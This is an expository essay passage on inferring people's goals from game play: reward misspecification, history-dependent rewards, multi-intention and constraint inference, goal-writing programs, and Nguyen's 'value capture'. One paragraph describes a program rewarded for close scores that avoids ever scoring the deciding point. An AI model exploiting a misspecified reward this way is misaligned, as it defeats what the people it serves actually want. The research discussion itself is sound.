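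Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that small errors can have huge effects, but only by constructing a player whose oddities fall on exactly the actions in the data. Under a condition that they consider reasonable, they prove that

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/k) × average error in the model

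Here k is a positive constant, and the error in the model measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the player's real ones. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward, so better models of people should lead to better inferences. Hong and colleagues tested this in simple mazes and in *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft, using simulated and human play. Small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

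The condition, called *strong log-concavity*, roughly means that people's choices respond steadily to what they want. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because they start to like chocolate even more. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues mostly leave this condition unexamined and also assume that a single reward function fits the data best, which is seldom true.

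A player with a strict rule against the weapon does not meet the condition. They make the same choices whether points matter to them a little or a lot, so an observer cannot infer from those choices how much they care about points. The optimistic result may hold for many ordinary players, but it is not guaranteed for players with self-imposed rules.

### Options the player never considered

A researcher can also be wrong about which options a player was choosing between. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

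A self-imposed rule has much the same effect. If an Ironman player never considers trading, their gathering ore by hand is not evidence of how much they would like to trade. But a researcher who includes trading among the player's options will treat every hour of mining as a decision not to trade.

Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of error in mazes containing lava. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square marked as the goal, and the best of these crossed some lava. The robot assumed the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but did not reach the goal, so it badly misjudged what the person wanted and performed poorly.

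Not all such errors do harm. In the main experiments, the typical loss was zero for every kind of error. Freedman and colleagues also prove that some errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same thing from either set of options. The largest losses came when the robot wrongly believed that the best option was open to the person and also overlooked some options the person had. In the most extreme cases, the robot learned the opposite of what it should have. Assuming that an Ironman can trade is a good example of wrongly believing the best option is open, since trading is often the fastest way to progress.

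### Rewards that depend on the past

So far, the player's rule has applied to each guard separately, but many players want to finish the whole game without ever using the weapon. A *Markov* reward function, which depends only on the current situation and action, cannot express this goal. Suppose two players stand in the same place at the end of the game with the same health and equipment, and only one of them used the weapon, hours earlier. Their situations are identical, so a Markov reward function gives them the same reward for finishing.

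A penalty for each use does not solve this. Suppose a clean run is worth 50 extra points to a player. Using the weapon on the first guard would gain 4 points but forfeit the 50. After that, each further use gains 4 points and loses nothing. The player should therefore avoid the weapon until the first use, then either restart or use it on everyone. By contrast, a player who dislikes each use should keep avoiding the weapon even after using it once.

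A researcher who ignores the order of events can easily misread such a player. If the player slips at the tenth of 20 guards and uses the weapon on every guard after that, the log records 11 uses. Pooling all 20 guards suggests that the player hardly cares whether they use the weapon, although they cared a great deal until the slip and not at all afterwards.

The solution is to let the reward depend on the past. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) defines a reward for the whole sequence of situations up to the present. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) credits this idea to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove in 1996. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) suggests that tasks that depend on the past may be more common in practice than tasks that do not.

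Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the entire history can always be treated as part of the current situation. This works in principle, but after 30 guards there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible histories of using or sparing, so a learning method would encounter almost none of them.

A "never" rule needs much less memory than that. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes reward functions with a small, fixed amount of memory. A clean run needs only two settings, "clean" and "broken". The memory starts at "clean" and changes permanently to "broken" when the player first uses the weapon. Finishing earns the extra 50 points only if the setting is still "clean". A rule that allows three uses would need a few more settings. But a player who wanted to spare exactly as many guards as they attacked, in a game of any length, would need an unlimited count, which no fixed number of settings can provide.

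A small memory helps only if it records what the player cares about. *NetHack* already tracks whether a player has been a pacifist, so a researcher could add that record to the description of the current situation. In most games, the researcher would first have to guess what the player cares about.

Style can also depend on the past. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some goals cannot be written as a Markov reward function, such as always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. To make "always left" and "always up" equally good, a reward function has to make left and up equally good at every square along the way. Zigzagging between them is then just as good, even though the player wants to avoid it.

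Another of their examples can be adapted to the weapon. Suppose a player goes through two rooms and wants to use the weapon in exactly one of them, without caring which. Let a be the extra reward for using it in the first room and b the extra reward in the second. Using it only in the first room must be better than never using it, so a must be above zero. But using it only in the second room must be better than using it in both, so b must be greater than a + b, which means a must be below zero. No value of a meets both conditions. A reward function could easily express the goal if the reward in the second room also depended on what happened in the first.

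Abel and colleagues also generated random goals of this kind for small artificial environments and found that Markov reward functions could express only some of them in nearly every setting they tried. They also prove that a goal can have a suitable reward function in each of two games but no single function that works in both. A player can therefore keep the same style in both games even though no single Markov reward function describes it in both.

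### Why striving play is harder to write down

In principle, adding memory can account for a player's wish for a clean run or a consistent style, because the game's history contains everything that matters to the player. Striving play, which means taking up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle, also depends on things outside the game. A puzzle that absorbs someone for an hour the first time is tedious the next day, when they remember the answer. Two players might even press the same buttons in the same order, one working hard and the other half asleep. The game's record would be identical, but only the first player would have had the struggle they wanted.

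A researcher might instead reward close scores, as a sign of struggle. Suppose a program earns a reward for every minute the players' scores are within two points of each other. When the game is tied at 9–9 and the next point decides it, a striving player tries as hard as possible to win, but the program does best by never scoring that point. It behaves like the boy in Nguyen's example who kept giving his father money so that their game of Monopoly would not end.

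A better attempt would use different rewards at different times. The player would be rewarded for the struggle they expect while choosing a game, its settings and an opponent, and then for winning once play began. This describes the children in the tossing game fairly well, since they chose harder settings for fun and then tried to hit the blocks.

Even then, the reward for choosing a game has to depend on how difficult the player would find it, which changes as they learn, get tired or lose interest. Striving play might fit into an ordinary reward function if a researcher added skill, effort and mood to the description of the situation. But a game log records none of these directly. Inferring them from play brings back the original problem, because a player who wins less often may have become less skilled or started to care about something else.

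## How a learner can find out what players want

Behaviour alone fits any goal, so a researcher who stops treating the score as the goal has to assume something else. The new assumption can be fairly modest, for example that players' aims fall into a few groups, or that a player's tastes stay the same from one game to the next.

### Several aims in one set of recordings

If half the players in a log take nine of every ten coins and the other half take one of every ten, pooling their recordings would make coins look worthless, as it did with gold in the *Spelunky* example. *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) showed how to sort recordings into groups and infer each group's reward function at the same time.

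Their technique, *expectation–maximization*, starts from a rough guess and improves it. The first guess might be that one group takes each coin 60% of the time and the other 40%. A player who took nine coins out of ten fits the first group about 26 times better, so the method gives that player a 96% probability of belonging to it. It then recalculates each group's rate from its likely members. The rates move to 87% and 13%, then to about 90% and 10% after one more round. If β is 1, a coin is worth about 2.2 to one group and −2.2 to the other.

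The researcher usually has to say in advance how many groups there are. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) avoids this by grouping recordings that look alike before inferring a reward for each group. In the paper's tests, this worked better than an earlier method. But players who move alike for different reasons will end up in the same group, so the method would not separate a striving player from someone who only wants to win.

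One person's aim can also change during a game. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) studied 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games, where players choose how much money to put into a shared pot. If there are four players and each coin in the pot pays 0.4 to everyone, a player who contributes one coin loses 0.6 of a coin and the other three gain 1.2 between them. The paper's model lets a player switch from round to round between hidden intentions, each with its own reward function. Going from one intention to two, roughly a cooperative one and a selfish one, improved the fit most.

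The model identified people who almost always contributed and others who almost never did. It also classed 21.4% of players as "Switchers", who changed intention nearly half the time. Hausladen and colleagues interpret this as active experimentation rather than noise. The evidence for that is thin, because someone who chose at random every round would also seem to switch about half the time. Switchers also responded only weakly to what the rest of their group did. The share of Switchers fell from 41% in seven-round games to zero in thirty-round games. People may settle on one intention when they have longer to play, though other differences between the experiments could also explain the fall.

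Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, let the chance of each intention depend on everything that has happened so far. This could help with a player who keeps to a rule until the first slip and then abandons it. In tests on an artificial maze, mice in a labyrinth and recordings of robot arms, the model predicted new behaviour better than earlier methods. Applying such methods to a big commercial game may be difficult. According to *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), most work on multiple intentions can only handle situations that fit into separate categories, and a study of students' behaviour used just 17 such features.

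### Rules as well as rewards

A player who never trades may be following a rule. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews the field of inferring such rules from behaviour. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start with a known reward function and predict how people would behave if nothing were off limits. They then look for things that people were predicted to do often but never did.

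If p is the share of unrestricted runs that would break a proposed rule, and none of the N recorded runs breaks it, then adding the rule makes the recordings more probable by a factor of

(1 / (1 − p))ᴺ

Suppose a *RuneScape* player with ordinary goals has a 50% chance of trading in any given week. Ten weekly logs without a trade are then 1,024 times more probable if the player has a rule against trading than if the player has ordinary goals. If the weekly chance is only 1%, the factor is about 1.1, and the logs are almost no evidence of a rule.

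Scobee and Sastry tried this on 16 volunteers walking across a room with an obstacle on the floor. They had already inferred an ordinary reward function from people crossing the room without the obstacle. The method correctly found that the middle of the room was blocked, but it also ruled out three open places. A stricter threshold for accepting a rule would produce fewer false rules but miss more real ones.

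The method requires every recording to respect the rule, so a single accidental trade would prevent it from finding an Ironman's rule against trading. Scobee and Sastry hoped to relax this requirement in later work. A bigger difficulty is that the method requires a known reward function. This remains a standard assumption, and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also makes it.

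Researchers often do not know what reward a player is seeking. If a researcher assumes that NotEntirelySure wanted points in *Super Mario Bros.*, the method will infer a rule against coins. That rule does not explain the waiting at the flagpoles, because a player who wanted points but avoided coins would still hurry to collect the time bonus. The researcher would have to add rules against finishing early and stomping on enemies, although a wish for a low score explains all three behaviors. It would be better to follow the obstacle experiment and learn a person's ordinary reward function before they take up the rule, for instance from the games of *Pokémon* they played before their first Nuzlocke.

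### Changing the game

Watching the same person in several versions of a game can reveal much more than watching them longer in one. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split what a person wants in each task into two parts:

Y = θ + R

R is the task's reward, which the researcher knows. θ is what the person brings to every task, such as a dislike of danger, and the researcher has to infer it.

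Suppose a player's taste for a risky route, θ, lies between −1 and 1, and the game adds a bonus or penalty, R, for taking it. The player takes the route whenever θ + R is above zero, so a designer can estimate θ by changing R from one version of the game to the next. If the player takes the route with no bonus, θ is above 0. If they still take it with a penalty of 0.5, θ is above 0.5, and the next penalty to try is 0.75. Each version halves the remaining range, so ten versions narrow it from 2 to about 0.002. Amin and colleagues prove that one version can test every situation at once, so a more complicated θ doesn't require more versions.

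This works only if the researcher can choose the tasks freely. When somebody else chooses them, the researcher's program has to act for the person, who corrects it whenever it does noticeably worse than they would have. Amin and colleagues prove a limit on the number of corrections. If five features matter and the person corrects any loss greater than 0.1, the limit is about 270. That many corrections would be needed only in the worst case, but it is a lot to ask of somebody who wants help with a game.

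The method avoids the impossibility theorem by assuming that people always act in their own best interests, but real players make mistakes. In the guessing game, one early error permanently sends the search into the wrong half, and a player who chooses wrongly 10% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting all ten answers right. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer would raise that chance to about 92%.

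The researcher also has to know how much R matters to the player. A *Super Mario 64* runner in the 0 Star category will not pick up a star for any number of points, though the same runner would collect all 120 in another category. In the guessing game, the bonus would keep rising, the runner would refuse it each time, and the estimated value of a star to the runner would be −1, the lowest value allowed.

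### Watching what people choose to play

Players change the game themselves when they pick a mode or a difficulty setting. Suppose a player wins 90% of games on easy and 50% on hard, and the game gives the same prize for a win on either setting. A player who keeps choosing hard gives up an average of four wins in every ten games, so they must be getting something other than the prize from playing on hard.

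Even children's choices can reveal what they want. In Beach Bowling, 54 of 80 children made the game harder when playing for fun than when playing to win stickers. But how much a choice of mode reveals depends on which modes are offered. Players may not know how hard "hard" is, or may choose it to practise or to impress their friends. Modes also tend to differ in several ways at once. The *ARC Raiders* rounds without robbery, for example, also had poorer loot. A researcher working with a developer could vary one feature at a time, which would turn the choice of modes into a series of tasks like Amin and colleagues'.

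### Asking players to write down a goal

A learner could instead ask players what they want, but most questionnaires offer a fixed list of motives, and few lists would include "finish *Super Mario Bros.* with 500 points". In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) let people make up their own goals and then wrote each one as a short computer program.

Researchers built a simulated child's bedroom, with balls, blocks, a bin, shelves and other ordinary objects, and recruited people online to explore it and invent a game. The game had to be for one player, use only what was in the room and have a scoring system. Participants described any preparation, the play and the scoring in separate text boxes, and could then try the game and revise it. The researchers kept 98 games after removing unclear descriptions, duplicates and games that broke the restrictions.

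They translated the games by hand into a small programming language. Every program has a section that describes the play and one that gives the score, and some also describe how to set up the room or when the game ends. Throwing a ball into the bin, for example, becomes a sequence of three conditions:

| Kind of condition | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Once | The player is holding a ball |
| Hold (for a stretch of time) | The ball is moving and the player is not holding it |
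| Once | The ball is in the bin |

The scoring section might then give one point each time the sequence happens. A computer can run this program on a recording of someone playing to calculate their score. Like a reward machine, the program tracks the order of events, so it can express goals that depend on what happened earlier.

The programs also show how people invent goals. Participants reused a few simple pieces. The five most common accounted for 47.5% of all uses, while half of the 126 pieces appeared only once. People also used common sense without being told to, mostly throwing balls and stacking blocks. Nobody proposed stacking balls.

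Of the 98 participants, 86 did something in the room that satisfied at least part of their own program, and 56 satisfied all of it. So what people wrote usually matched what they did, at least partly. The others may have failed at a difficult game or not bothered to play it, since the researchers did not pay them to. Some of the matches could be accidental, because anyone exploring a room full of balls may throw one into a bin.

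### Generating new goals

Davidson and colleagues then built a model that generates games. It has to distinguish plausible games from implausible ones before it can search for new ones, so they first made bad examples. They made 1,024 altered versions of each human game, each time replacing a random part of its program with randomly generated code. Most of the results were grammatical but made little sense. The model learned a *fitness* score, a weighted sum of features of the program, that rates the human games above the altered ones. The features include whether the scoring section uses everything the game defines, and whether anyone in the recordings had performed the actions the game calls for.

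To find new games, the model keeps an archive with 2,000 slots, each for a different kind of game, such as one with two throwing tasks and no stacking. The model picks a game from the archive, changes part of it or combines it with another, and checks which slot the new game belongs in. The new game is added if that slot is empty or holds a game with lower fitness. The search starts from random programs rather than the human games, which would occupy only 47 slots.

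A hundred people then rated some of the games from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. "Matched" games came from slots that a human game would also occupy, and "unmatched" games came from the other slots.

| Average rating | Human games | Matched games | Unmatched games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
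| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The differences between human and matched games were not statistically significant. In most pairs, the two games rewarded largely different actions, so the matched games were not just copies. When the model made kinds of games that people had not made, it often combined sensible parts into an incoherent game.

Human and matched games may have tied partly because of how the researchers presented them. The language model GPT-4 wrote every game's description from its program, even for the human games, so raters never saw a participant's own words. The human games averaged only 2.81 for being human-like, below the middle of the scale, which suggests that something recognizable was lost in the rewriting. Games with higher fitness also tended to get higher ratings for fun but lower ones for creativity. The fitness model has learned what a typical game looks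 like, and would probably have given low scores to many of the odder challenges players invent.

### From play back to program

A method that infers goals would have to run this in reverse, starting with a recording and finding the program the player had in mind. Davidson and colleagues suggest using their programs this way, with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | play) ∝ P(play | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a player throws five balls into the bin from a heap that is half balls and half blocks. The player's goal may be to throw in balls or to throw in any toy. Suppose also that the "any toy" goal is three times as common among players. Someone with that goal who grabbed toys at random would pick five balls only one time in 32. The odds are therefore 32 to 3 in favour of "balls", a probability of about 91%.

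Even this small example needs three things that are hard to get. The first is P(goal), the share of people who would have each goal. The fitness score is a start, but it measures how plausible a game looks, not how often people play it. The second is P(play | goal), which requires a model of how somebody with that goal would behave, including their mistakes. People may throw balls because balls are easier to throw, which would make the five balls much weaker evidence. The third is a way to find the right program among an unlimited number of them.

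Language models may help with the last of these. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes programs that might explain an agent's behaviour. The system then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the programs that predict the agent's actions. If it allows a 10% chance of error and there are five possible actions, a program that gets two more actions wrong than its rival becomes about 1,300 times less probable. *RevengeBench* (2026) includes a similar method that also gives more weight to shorter programs.

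These programs describe an agent's behavior without identifying its goal. The program "Pick up the nearest ball and throw it at the bin" might predict every throw in one room but be useless in a room where the bin is behind a door, because a person who wanted the ball in the bin would open the door. The method in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to inferring goals. It writes programs that represent possible intentions behind a few demonstrations, then tests each one by checking how a planner with that intention would act.

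The bedroom recordings would make a good test. A researcher could hide the 98 written games, infer a program from each person's play and compare it with what that person wrote, rather than with a designer's score. The 56 people who satisfied their whole program would be the fairest cases, since nobody can infer a goal from a recording in which the player never pursued it.

### Help for people who want the struggle

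Even if one of these methods correctly infers that a player is trying to win, a program that then wins the game for them takes away the struggle a striving player wanted. Nguyen makes a similar point about fly-fishing in *The Score*. Trying to catch fish teaches an angler to notice insects, plants and the rhythm of the river, and Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2026) quotes the conclusion: "Catching fish is the goal—but not the purpose—of fly-fishing." A helper that simply handed over the fish would meet the goal without giving the angler that experience.

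In their research on repeated inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), Amin and colleagues measure a helper's mistakes by how much worse its actions are than the person's own best actions, judged by the person's reward function. One of their examples is a self-driving car that has to park, which few people do for the challenge. But in a game, a program that played exactly as the player would have would make no mistakes by this measure, even though the player only watched.

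The reward function could depend on who made each move, so that a win by the helper counts for less than a win by the player. The helper would then need to learn how much less, which varies between players. David Harr, who built a machine to earn his last two *Perfect Dark Zero* achievements, would presumably have been delighted with a program that earned them for him, but the *Guitar Hero* player who practised for months to master the hardest songs probably would not want one.

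One way to learn what players want is to offer help and see who accepts. A game could let players skip a level after several failures, or choose between a hint and a full solution. Somebody who always skips probably wants to get to the end, and somebody who takes the hint but never the solution probably wants to solve at least part of the puzzle alone. But the offer itself could make the game less enjoyable, just as a climber who knows that a lift is waiting may enjoy the climb less, even without using it. The learner should therefore probably make such offers sparingly.

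Helping a striving player might also mean finding a well-matched opponent or teaching a skill. Whether such help is welcome depends on the person. Nguyen, for example, would have turned down free racquetball lessons to keep his matches with his spouse even. Secretly adjusting the difficulty is less promising, since it made no significant difference to enjoyment when Cutting and colleagues tried it.

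### When a score changes what people want

All these methods treat a person's wants as existing before anyone measures them. Nguyen argues in *The Score* that a score can also change what a person wants. He calls this *value capture*, in which a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simple measure of success and comes to be guided by that measure instead. He told Science Friday that it happened to him with dieting, rock climbing and philosophy. At first he could mostly ignore the scoring system, but over time he came to care about the number itself.

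C. Thi Nguyen's main example is philosophy. According to 99% Invisible, nobody told him to care about the rankings of journals and departments, but everyone around him talked about them, and he began to assume that success meant climbing them. He became so bored with his writing that he nearly quit after ten years. Then he ignored the rankings and followed his curiosity. In WNYC Studios' *The Danger of Keeping Score*, he says the same thing happens with bestseller lists and the size of scientists' grants. Clare (2026), in *The Score by C Thi Nguyen review*, describes becoming obsessed with points on the language app Duolingo and putting the leaderboard ahead of learning.

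When people are scored, their behaviour may show what they have learned to want because of the score. An IRL method applied to Nguyen's ten years of publications would have inferred that he wanted a high ranking. This would have been correct in a sense, and it would have predicted his next paper fairly well. But a helper that used it to get him into better journals would have given him more of what was making him miserable.

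Chasing a score may also show only that people need it for something else. A young academic who doesn't care about rankings might still chase them because a job depends on them. One test is to remove whatever depends on the score. Someone who was using it as a means should soon lose interest, while someone whose values it has captured should keep chasing it. Neither reaction shows that a change in values was bad, since a person who took up running to fill in a chart may come to love running.

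Value capture is a particular problem for repeated IRL, which assumes that θ stays the same while the researcher varies R. If people gradually come to care about whatever the task rewards, R changes θ, and a researcher who tries many scoring systems on someone may be changing what they are trying to measure. The same concern applies to programs that learn from institutions' records. The University of Utah gives the example of software that predicts student success and optimizes for graduation rates, which do not measure whether students became more curious or creative.

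Most of this evidence is personal stories, so it doesn't show how common value capture is or how long it lasts, though Nguyen's own story suggests that it can be reversed. Martin (2026), in *Book Review*, objects that Nguyen often conflates games with other things to connect his two subjects, the nature of games and the game-like structures that trap people in ordinary life. Martin is also unimpressed by Nguyen's answer to whether readers can stop playing somebody else's game: "It's incredibly hard, and I don't have a great answer here."

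The charge that Nguyen conflates game scores with official rankings has some force. By Suits's definition, a player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible. Journal rankings do not make philosophy possible, since philosophers worked without them for more than two thousand years. But Nguyen distinguishes the two. He asks why scores bring so much joy in games but are deadening in official rankings, and part of his answer concerns who chooses them. In Audible's *Once you know “The Score,” you’ll see it everywhere*, he says he worries that people will stop designing their own scoring systems and let large institutions do it for them.

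### Where games differ from work and health

Who chooses the score also affects what a learner can infer. People can usually leave a game whenever they like, so those who keep playing probably get something from it. But a warehouse worker who meets a target every day for five years may hate the job and need the wages. The jobs people choose are also weak evidence of what they want, because their options depend on where they live, what they can afford and who will hire them.

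Games can be hard to leave too. Some speedrunners stream for a living, and Dan Hsu said that he had tortured himself to complete a *Call of Duty* game. But players have mostly agreed to a game's stakes, and they can drop its goals more easily than they can drop their need for a salary or healthy blood pressure. Experiments in games are also less harmful. A developer can halve the value of loot for a week to see how players react, but halving workers' wages or patients' painkillers would do real harm.

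A helper that learned about people mainly from games could therefore conclude that people like obstacles, and leave in place the ones they want removed. This is the opposite of the mistake that ruins a striving player's match. Most patients would rather be well without a struggle, and most people filling in a tax return would be happy for someone else to do it. Some people do want to struggle at work, such as a carpenter who prefers hand tools or a mathematician who would rather not be told the proof. The same person may want a program to do their accounts but not to help with their crossword.
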